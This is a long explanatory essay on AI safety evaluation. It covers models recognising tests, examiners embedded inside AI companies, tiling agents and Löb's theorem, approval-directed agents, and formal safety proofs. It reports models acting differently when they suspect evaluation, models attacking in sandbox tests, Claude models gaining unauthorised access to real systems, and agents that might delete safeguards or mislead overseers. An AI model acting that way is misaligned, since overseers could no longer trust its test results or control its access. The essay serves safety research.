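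Järviniemi and colleagues had the same problem with the earlier models. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, while later Anthropic models, which attacked far less, mentioned one much more often. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the later models had become safer or better at recognising the test.

### How recognition weakens a test result

An agent's failure rate in use is at most its failure rate in tests plus the total variation distance between the situations it meets in tests and in use. If the agent suspects it is being tested in a share a of test runs and a smaller share b of real tasks, that distance is at least a − b.

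Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an OpenAI study in which six models voiced suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of runs of one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the examined episodes of real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The difference for each model is at least 57 − 23.5 = 33.5 percentage points, so even after a perfect test result, the bound couldn't guarantee a failure rate below 33.5% in real use of Codex. If an agent could always tell tests from real tasks, the distance would be 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing.

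As with snow and self-driving cars, though, the actual failure rate depends on how the agent responds to the difference between tests and real tasks. Suppose three agents each suspect they are being tested in 90% of tests and 10% of real tasks (these rates and those below are invented).

| | Failure rate when suspicious | Failure rate when not suspicious | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in use |
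|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Agent B | 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 18.1% |
| Agent C | 3.2% | 0.2% | 2.9% | 0.5% |

For Agent B, the test result is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, and the rate in use is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.1%. The three agents have identical test results, and running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 2.9% more precisely.

An agent can also seem to improve just because it recognises more tests. If an earlier version of Agent B had suspected only 10% of tests, it would have failed 18.1% of all tests. The new version fails 2.9%, although it behaves the same as before both when it suspects a test and when it doesn't. We can't tell from Anthropic's published percentages how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1%, if any, has this cause.

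Agent C is a plausible case because an agent might well take more risks if it thought that nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish an agent's suspicion that its surroundings are simulated, which may make it more reckless, from its suspicion that someone is testing its conduct, which may make it more careful. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack in a real setting.

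Agent C would still be dangerous if it mistook reality for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the agent believes it is in a simulation.

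### Volkswagen's emissions software

Regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently during tests. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The cars ran their full emissions controls only during the tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but a language model could come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

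Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The European Union was already preparing tests of this kind and made them compulsory for new car models from September 2017. Each test lasts 90 to 120 minutes and covers towns, country roads and motorways. The EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in these tests and later lowered this to 1.43 times. It also kept the laboratory test, which makes it easier to compare cars under identical conditions.

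### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently. A careful driver who notices a police car behind her has no reason to change how she drives. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model thinks someone is testing it. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its published principles for Claude.

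Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings to look for awareness of being tested. The tools linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model might mention that it suspects a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway.

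Järviniemi and colleagues found that models which thought they were in an alignment evaluation generally didn't attack. By contrast, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's behavior depends partly on what it thinks the test is for. An examiner therefore can't correct every test result by the same factor.

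OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so test results can help rank models even if they don't predict exact failure rates. The sandbox figures therefore support the claim that Mythos 5.2 is safer than Mythos 5 in this respect. They give weaker support to the claim that it would misbehave in only 3.1% of similar situations in use, which is the kind of claim needed to certify a maximum failure rate.

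The most direct evidence would come from pairs of scenarios that differ only in signs that they are tests. If those signs change how much an agent suspects a test, but it fails equally often in both versions, then suspicion probably doesn't matter for that kind of task. A large effect would be easy to find. An agent like B would fail about 1 run in 100 if it always suspected a test, and 20 in 100 if it never did. But an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, at the usual 5% significance level, would take roughly 23,500 runs of each version.

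Sorting existing results by whether the agent said it suspected a test takes less work but is less reliable. The scenarios that look most artificial may also offer the strongest temptations, and an agent may suspect a test without saying so. Mythos 5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 2% of AISI's runs, but when the researchers asked what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45%. The question may itself have suggested some of those answers.

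Examiners can also make the tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test system whose records no tested model could reliably distinguish from data on real use. But OpenAI warns that the next generation of models may easily recognise an environment that seemed real to the previous one. The closest equivalent of Europe's on-road tests is to examine records of agents doing real work, which outsiders can do only if a company gives them access.

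### Examiners who stay inside the company

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR evaluators' reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

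OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four organisations that study AI systems: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Examiners who stay at a company can follow successive models, including those the company uses internally before release. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that this estimate concerned an internal model newer than the one behind Mythos 5.2. An assessment done only at release would come too late to cover the use of such a model in research.

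Outside scrutiny has already helped Anthropic find an incident it had overlooked. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and had found three incidents. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a group that the search had missed, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

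Standing examination is a continuing cost, but it needn't grow with every action. If six examiners cost $3 million a year and the company's agents took a billion actions in that year (invented figures), the cost would be 0.3 cents per action. The comparison with banks is weaker on enforcement, because bank examiners work for public authorities that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR is a nonprofit with no legal power to stop a release.

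## Approving a successor whose actions cannot be predicted

An examiner can study a model's past actions, but a certificate concerns its future ones, which are hardest to foresee when the model is more capable than the examiner. For example, the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't have predicted all its moves. Anyone able to do that could have played just as well by making the same moves.

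Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game. In *Vingean reflection* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky explains that this gave them good grounds for believing that it would play to win and do so effectively, although they couldn't picture the game that would follow. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the theory of AI safety. His general rule, which he calls Vinge's Principle after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that whoever builds an agent must usually approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do. The exceptions are simple agents, such as a thermostat, whose every action the builder can list. Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent without knowing exactly what it will do.

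Deep Blue's programmers had to approve its policy, rather than review its moves one at a time, to benefit from its greater skill at chess. Before the match there were no moves to review. During the match, a programmer could have vetoed every move that looked like a mistake, but some of those would have been the moves that made Deep Blue the better player.

An approval can cover every action a successor might take, even if those actions can't be predicted, as long as it doesn't depend on listing them. For example, Necula and Lee's proofs covered every packet that a filter might receive, without listing the packets.

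Vinge's Principle also applies to an AI agent that designs a successor or rewrites its own code. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that such an agent must reason about its future self as it would about anything else in its environment. The successor also needs to be more capable than its maker, or there is little point in building it.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled this situation mathematically in a paper that Yudkowsky announced in 2013 under the heading *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The agents in the model act only on proofs. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a design of this type, the Gödel machine, in 2003. According to *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), it can rewrite any part of its own code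 once its internal proof searcher has justified the change.

Suppose an agent controls the valves of a chemical plant, and its goal is that the plant never explodes. It reasons with a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules of inference. Let S(b) mean "action b is safe" and □S(b) mean "T proves S(b)". The agent takes an action b only after finding a proof of S(b) in T.

One of its possible actions is to hand the controls to a faster successor that follows the same rule. Before doing so, it has to prove that the handover is safe:

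1. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will take an action b only if T proves S(b).
2. The successor will find proofs that the agent hasn't found, so the agent can't tell which actions it will take.
3. The agent therefore has to show that any action the successor might take is safe, using only the fact that T proves it safe.
4. So T must prove □S(b) → S(b) for every action b.

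The statement in step 4 means that whatever T proves about safety is true. When a system can prove this about another system, or about itself, logicians say that it trusts that system. The engineers who chose T presumably believe the statement, or they would have chosen a different system. But the agent needs a proof of the statement, and it accepts only proofs in T.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about any formal system T that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. For any statement X,

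if T proves □X → X, then T proves X.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system cannot prove that its own proof of a statement would be correct unless it can already prove the statement.

The theorem follows from a better-known result by Kurt Gödel, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose that T proves □X → X but does not prove X.
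2. Add "X is false" to T as an extra axiom, and call the result T*. T* is consistent, because a contradiction in T* would amount to a proof of X in T.
3. T* proves that □X is false, since X is false in T* and □X would imply X.
4. A proof in T* can repeat the reasoning of step 2: T doesn't prove X, so T* is consistent. T* therefore proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's result, a consistent system can't do this. The supposition in step 1 is therefore impossible, and T proves X.

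If T could prove, for every action, that the action is safe whenever T proves it safe, then by Löb's theorem T would prove every action safe, even closing every relief valve at once. The agent's rule would no longer exclude anything. If T could also prove that even one action is dangerous, it would be inconsistent. A consistent system that can prove at least one action dangerous therefore can't prove that all its safety proofs are correct, as the handover requires.

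The difficulty can arise even when the agent understands its successor's program perfectly. It is therefore separate from Rice's theorem, which limits what anyone can work out about arbitrary programs.

The obstacle also disappears if the successor submits its actions one at a time. When the successor finds a proof that opening a certain valve is safe, the first agent can check the proof and accept it, because it is an ordinary proof in T. An agent that relies on proofs can therefore judge each of its successor's actions, even though it can't approve the policy. Deep Blue's programmers had the opposite problem, since they approved its policy without being able to usefully judge each move.

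### A chain in which each system is weaker

A formal system can include the assumption that a weaker system's theorems are true. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic plus a description of the plant. T₁ adds axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves about safety is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂.

| Agent | System it reasons with | System it trusts | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
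| First | T₃ | T₂ | One that uses T₂ |
| Second | T₂ | T₁ | One that uses T₁ |
| Third | T₁ | T₀ | One that uses T₀ |
| Fourth | T₀ | None of these | None that uses T₀ |

The first agent doesn't have to examine the third, because building the third agent is one of the second agent's actions, and the first agent has already established that all of those actions are safe.

The fourth agent can't approve even an exact copy of itself. It might approve a successor that uses only part of T₀. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes, for example, that the standard axioms of set theory can prove the consistency of any finite subset of them. But each successor approved this way gives up more axioms.

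An agent doing ordinary engineering would seldom need the axioms lost between T₃ and T₀. The more serious problem is that the designer must fix the number of generations at the start. A chain that allows a million rewrites must begin with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, and after the last rewrite the agent cannot approve even a harmless improvement on these grounds.

### Remedies that keep the proofs

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to the tiling paper, suggests letting the successor think but not act. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean that some of the code cannot be rewritten. This fixed part, much like Necula and Lee's kernel, could then check the successor's proofs and carry out the actions. The checker never has to prove its own reliability, because the machine's owner trusts it. Checking is quick, so the machine keeps most of the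 benefit of a faster successor. However, the machine has to check a proof for every action, and it can never replace the checker with a better one.

Parametric polymorphism avoids the weakening chain by changing what the agents prove. The name comes from programming, where it describes code that works for any type of data. Here the agents' proofs have to work for any whole number κ. An agent proves that the plant won't explode in the next κ steps, instead of proving that it will never explode. In one version, all the agents use a single system P, which has the usual axioms plus the principle that if κ is greater than 0 and P proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

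An agent can then approve a successor that uses the same system:

1. The successor acts only when P proves that the following κ steps will be safe.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the additional principle implies that at least κ − 1 steps after the handover will be safe.
3. The handover takes one step, which the agent can prove safe directly.
4. Together these make κ safe steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.

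The successor can approve its own successor by the same argument, so the proof system doesn't get weaker from one successor to the next. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because a proof in P of a statement about κ is only taken to show that the corresponding statement about κ − 1 is true. The additional principle is also sound, by induction on κ. It is trivially true when κ is 0. If P's axioms are true when κ is n, then everything P proves is true when κ is n, which is what the principle asserts when κ is n + 1.

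An outside mathematician can therefore conclude that the plant stays safe for any number of steps, but the agents can't, because each proves safety for κ steps without knowing how large κ is. The method also works only for goals that can be divided into steps like this. The reply to the tiling paper called that paper's constructions clever but said they had a nonstandard flavour.

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) returns to an older idea, in which the agent proves that there will be safety proofs in the future instead of proving directly that its successor will be safe. Payor expects this to be brittle too, though he thinks it may be relevant to a general answer.

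### Probabilities instead of proofs

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). Also in 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz described a system that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If the system gives a statement a probability strictly between two numbers, it assigns probability 1 to the claim that this probability lies between them.

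Let L be the sentence "the system gives L a probability below 50%". If the probability of L were below 50%, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of L, which would make the probability 100%. If it were above 50%, the system would be certain that L is false, which would make the probability 0%. The only consistent value is exactly 50%, which avoids the contradiction because the system can't tell whether the probability it gives L is 50% or very slightly less.

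No real computer could run such a system. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Abram Demski, who worked on these problems at MIRI, makes a further objection to reflective oracles, a related construction. They let a computation see the result of any computation in advance, including its own. An agent is easy to trust when you can foresee everything it will do, so the construction assumes away the difficulty that Vinge's Principle describes.

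Any doubt about whether a successor is safe also compounds over many generations. If each agent is 99.9% sure that its successor is safe, and the risks are independent, the chance that 1,000 successors are all safe is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

Logical induction, introduced in 2016 by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, is a computable but very slow method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It simulates a market in which simple programs bet on these statements, and it uses the market prices as probabilities. It sets the prices so that no program from a broad class can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the prices contained a lasting error that such a program could detect, the program would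 profit from it, so the method corrects these errors over time, including errors about its own later beliefs.

This guarantee applies in the long run, and Demski and colleagues point out that the early probabilities can be almost anything. An overseer who has to approve a successor this week can't tell whether enough time has passed for the guarantee to apply.

### An agent with no reason to rewrite itself

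Demski and colleagues instead look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected value trusts its later self. An agent trusts its later self, in their sense, if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self when it had the chance.

Many agents would fail this test. Suppose someone who can predict an agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that considers only its current situation will refuse. If it foresees this before the toss, it has a reason to rewrite itself. An agent that follows updateless decision theory takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays the $10 and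 has no need to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself:

- **Fairness:** modifying itself to respond in a certain way is worth exactly as much as responding in that way without the modification.
- **Limited modification:** each modification changes the response to only one situation, and can't force another modification.
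- **Coordination:** the agent's best response to one situation is still the best when it takes its best response to another into account.
- **Knowledge of the procedure:** the agent knows what rule it will use to choose, though not what it will choose.
- **Faith in its choices:** the agent expects whatever it chooses later to be worth at least as much as the best option.

In an invented example of the argument, an agent can bind itself today to refuse a request tomorrow. Refusing would be worth 6 and agreeing 8. Binding itself to refuse is worth 6, by fairness. Leaving the decision until tomorrow is worth at least 8, by faith in its choices. Binding itself to agree would be worth 8, which is no better than waiting.

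The result depends mostly on the faith assumption. The agent must already know that its choice tomorrow will be worth at least 8, though it needn't know that it will agree. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they concede that the assumption almost violates Vinge's Principle. They also call the limits on modification severe and describe their results as mathematical sketches.

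An agent that never strictly prefers a modification may still make one that it considers equally good. For example, it could remove a safeguard if doing so makes no difference to the value it expects. The theorem also applies to an agent with harmful goals, which would have no reason to improve them.

The 2025 theorem assumes that only a special class of actions modifies the agent and that these actions always succeed. Demski's *understanding trust project update* (2026) describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, that relaxes these assumptions. In that paper, any action may disrupt the agent's reasoning, with a probability that the agent estimates.

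*Tiling Without Omniscience* lets the agent misjudge the value of its future choice by some amount ε. A modification can then look better than the best alternative by at most ε, because the error doesn't grow during the proof. Under further conditions, the average error falls to zero as the agent learns. One is that the probabilities of its responses in different situations are independent. This condition is unnecessary if the agent accepts results that may not be optimal, or if it must keep exploring its environment.

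An agent whose average error falls to zero can still make an unlimited number of errors. If it made a serious error on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 1,000 of them in the first million rounds, yet its average would keep falling. If one of those errors led it to permanently delete a safeguard, later learning might not undo the harm. An agent that can try out dangerous modifications to learn about them faces the same problem.

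In a discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski writes that he has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He thinks it more promising to prove safety properties of a whole system than to prove that every action meets some standard. He also thinks that tiling results are far from yielding practical advice, and in 2024 he knew of nobody else still working on them. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, he now wants to know when one logical inductor, representing human science, should trust another that represents progress in AI.

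### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed building agents that don't need this kind of trust. For each possible action, an approval-directed agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate that action after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer doesn't have to specify a goal for the agent to pursue in every future situation.

Christiano argues that mistakes would do less damage in such a system. If an overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent does careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might pursue it with all its ability and hide the error. In an essay reproduced on Arbital, an online encyclopedia, he adds that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to rule out some disastrous actions. For example, an agent could guess without a detailed model of its user that the user wouldn't approve of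 being killed.

The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Christiano gives the example of an agent that thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent crosses. Suppose instead, with invented ratings, that a safe crossing earns 1, a detour always earns 0.995 and a collapse earns 0. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent now takes the detour.

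An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits its performance. An approval-directed Deep Blue would have chosen the moves its programmers considered best, and Kasparov would probably have won. To address this, Christiano proposes improving the overseer along with the agent. A person starts by overseeing a weak system, and each pair of overseer and agent then helps build a slightly more capable pair.

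The overseer must also approve upgrades, and it rates a proposed change to how the agent chooses actions as it would any other action. The agent therefore never has to prove that its successor is trustworthy. But to rate the change well, the overseer has to judge what the new agent will do, and if the new agent is more capable than the overseer, Vinge's Principle applies to that judgement too. Upgrading in small steps makes the judgement easier but doesn't remove the problem.

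### Learning from a sample of ratings

Because an overseer can't consider every action at length, developers can collect ratings for a sample of actions, train a model to predict the ratings, and let the agent use the model's predictions for the other actions. Developers train language models with a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The savings can be large. Suppose each human rating costs $1.20, the training takes 20,000 ratings, and a prediction costs one cent (invented figures). The break-even point is

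N* = 24,000 / (1.20 − 0.01) ≈ 20,200 actions.

The method therefore saves effort once the agent has taken slightly more actions than the overseer has rated. A machine still scores each action, but the overseer's judgement affects most of them only through the sample, which serves as the certified distribution.

The predictions may be wrong for actions unlike those in the sample, and the agent's way of choosing makes such errors more common among the actions it takes. It chooses the action with the highest predicted rating, which may be a good action or a bad one that the model overrates. Suppose one possible action in 1,000 is harmful but so unfamiliar that the model rates it above every safe action. A test on randomly selected actions would show an error rate of 0.1%, but the agent's chance of choosing a harmful action rises with the number of actions it considers.

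| Actions considered before each choice | Chance of choosing a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% |

With the same model of approval, a more capable agent is therefore more dangerous because it considers more options. It may even find actions whose descriptions would mislead the overseer, and then even a perfect prediction of the overseer's rating offers no protection.

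Developers can reduce the problem by having the overseer rate actions the agent chooses rather than random ones, and by retraining the model on those ratings. The agent can also refer a case to the overseer when the predicted rating is uncertain. This brings back per-action review for unfamiliar cases, and it helps only if the model assigns high uncertainty to them.

### Whether trust needs proof

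Real agents act on evidence short of proof. A company appoints a new chief executive based on references and past work, AI developers release new models based on tests, and the FDA approves software updates in advance based on similar evidence. A critic can fairly object that Löb's theorem obstructs only an imaginary agent that won't act without a proof.

Defenders of the research reply that ordinary evidence may be too weak for an agent that modifies itself many times. If the total risk over a million modifications must stay below 1%, each modification can carry a risk of at most about one in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing that the risk is that low takes 300 million tests without a failure for each modification. With ten successors, the limit is about 0.1% each, which takes about 3,000 such tests per successor. Ordinary testing could provide that if the successors behaved in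 use as they did in the tests, but the Claude Mythos results are some reason to doubt that they would.

Yudkowsky also sees the problem in everyday thinking. A chess player who spends another minute on a move trusts that the extra thoughts will help, without knowing what they will be. People do this without proofs, which supports the critic. But nobody has a precise account of when such trust is justified, and an engineer would need one to build it into a machine. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* explores estimators that would base their conclusions on arguments short of a proof and revise those conclusions when given better arguments. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent such an estimator from trusting itself, but it is still unclear how one would work.

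The critic has the better argument about the few large upgrades that AI companies now make each year, because people can test each new model and withdraw it if it behaves badly. People wouldn't have time to test each version of an agent that rewrote itself thousands of times a day. Its owner would need a proof covering all the rewrites, a fixed part that the agent couldn't change, or a limit on how often it could rewrite itself.

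## The proposal to require safety proofs from advanced AI

Some researchers want to require safety proofs for advanced AI instead of leaving the choice to each owner. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful chips should run only programs that carry a machine-checked proof of their own safety. Their main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

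### Proofs for programs and for single actions

The proposal extends Necula and Lee's method from packet filters to AGI. An AI may write the program and its proof, but people keep control of the checker, which can be very simple. One checker for ordinary mathematics has about 300 lines of Python. The chip checks each program once, so the proof covers the whole policy.

Tegmark and Omohundro add provable contracts, secure hardware that permits a physical action only after checking that it complies with formal rules. Suppose terrorists used an AI to design a virus, then tried to order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. The DNA synthesiser would not fill the order without a proof that it was safe, and the drones would not fly without a proof either. Each proof covers a single action, so a machine reviews every action, and whoever wants the action has to find the proof.

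Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect such a proof for a language model itself, because its inner workings are too messy. They want to train neural networks, then use other tools to extract what the networks have learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automatic tool that turned a network trained to add numbers into a Python program, which his group then proved correct for all numbers. He calls this a toy example. A program that captured what a language model has learned may be too long to verify.

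They also argue that no other path guarantees control of AGI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a hostile AGI may find. But a proof can exist and still be far too long to use. A device with only 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, too many for anyone to write down a proof that goes through them one at a time.

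### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of methods with three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world
- **Specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable
- **Verifier:** a procedure that proves the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

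The proposal includes a world model because most safety requirements concern outcomes. A rule about a program's outputs can forbid a certain command, but a rule against injuring people requires a description of how the command affects them. Necula and Lee's imaginary processor was a small world model that covered only registers and memory.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Ad hoc testing is level 1 and a standard set of tests is level 2. They consider guarantees strong from level 8 upwards, where the verifier can run for a limited time and report how much of the system's behaviour it hasn't yet covered.

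The verifier can examine either the AI system or its outputs. An owner can also certify a system for a fixed period. When that period ends, the system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

| Method | What the proof covers | When a new proof is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Program that carries a proof | The whole policy | When the program changes |
| Provable contract | One action, such as a DNA order | For every action |
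| Guaranteed Safe AI, system verified | The whole policy, according to the world model | When the system, specification or world model changes |
| Guaranteed Safe AI, output verified | One output | For every output |
| Guaranteed Safe AI with a time limit | The policy for a fixed period | At the end of each period |

An AI's output can be a program. For example, an untrusted AI might design a controller for a power station. A single check of that output would then certify the controller's whole policy, but not the AI that designed it.

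### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, began a programme in 2024 to put these ideas into practice, with David Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to control the risks of other AI agents. It also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

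In November 2025 the programme cancelled a plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA also dropped the next phase of its work on physical systems and made cybersecurity its first application. It now rejects its earlier assumption that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, which matters because a gatekeeper offers little protection against a model that anyone can run without one.

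Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She wants to use AI to produce verified software and hardware, and later controllers for systems such as energy grids, so the programme now concentrates on certifying what AI produces. A funding call that closed in July 2026 sought teams to verify the most ambitious security-critical systems they could, and other teams to attack the results. The programme ends in late 2027.

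### Rice's theorem

One objection is that verifying advanced AI is mathematically impossible. This objection usually rests on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it.

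The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applied it to itself and did the opposite of the prediction, so the prediction would be wrong. Now let "safe" mean that a program never deletes the user's files, and suppose an algorithm could always recognise safe programs:

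1. Take any program X and any input w.
2. Write a new program that simulates X on w without letting it touch any files, and deletes all the files if the simulation ever stops.
3. The new program is safe exactly when X runs forever on w.
4. The algorithm for recognising safe programs would therefore reveal whether X stops on w, which Turing showed is impossible in general.

The same construction works for other properties, with a suitable action in place of deleting files.

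Jilk applies the theorem to agents. He considers specifications that forbid something but always leave the agent an acceptable action, and shows that no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it always meets such a specification. He points out that this doesn't rule out a proof about a particular agent. For instance, an agent that never acts is easy to prove safe.

If the specification lets an agent build only successors that also obey it, whether an action is allowed can depend on everything an arbitrary program will do. Even a governor that reviews each action can't always determine that. Jilk suggests that every successor could be required to use the same governor, but this would limit successors to the same kinds of input and output.

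### Self-modification and the 2026 impossibility paper

Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to agents that rewrite themselves. He applies Rice's theorem to a different property, whether an agent keeps the same safety status after its next rewrite. He concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and he regards such a system as no longer general. He also argues that having one AGI supervise another doesn't help, because the supervisor is just as hard to certify, as is any AGI that supervises it.

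He is right that no method can handle systems that rewrite themselves without restriction. A system that is safe today might contain the code of any other program and be about to replace itself with that program. Predicting whether the system will stay safe then requires deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe.

But his conclusion is too strong. He states that under his conditions no algorithm can predict whether a system known to be safe will stay safe, and his own example contradicts this. In that example, "safe" means giving an answer to every input, and the rewrite erases every answer except one. Every safe system therefore becomes unsafe at the next step, which is easy to predict, although finding out whether the system was safe to begin with is hard.

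A certificate can also last while the system keeps changing. Suppose an agent rewrites itself every hour but can reach a chemical plant only through a fixed gate that blocks any command to close the relief valves. One proof about the gate covers every later version of the agent. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if the agent can make only certain kinds of change, though he notes that this restriction reduces the agent's capacity for self-improvement.

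Another of his theorems states that a system can always evade a verifier that examines its behaviour on a finite number of inputs, which seriously limits testing. The theorem doesn't apply to a proof checker, because a proof checker reads the program's code, and one finite proof about that code can cover infinitely many inputs.

### Requiring the agent to supply the proof

Supporters of safety proofs reply that engineers can design a system to be provably safe and the checker can reject everything else, so nobody needs a test that works for every program. Omohundro gives this answer in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay Andrew Dickson posted in August 2024.

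Ammann cites some practical evidence for this from HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on systems that included a manned helicopter. However, the work needed to prove such systems correct has grown steeply with their size.

The checker also refuses safe programs that lack a short enough proof, and Rice's theorem implies that there will always be some. Suppose the checker accepts proofs of up to a million times the program's length. If every safe program had a proof within that limit, a computer could test any program by trying every possible proof up to the limit. The program would be safe if one of them was valid, and unsafe otherwise. That would be a perfect test for safety, which Rice's theorem rules out. The same argument applies to any other limit that a computer can calculate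 from the program.

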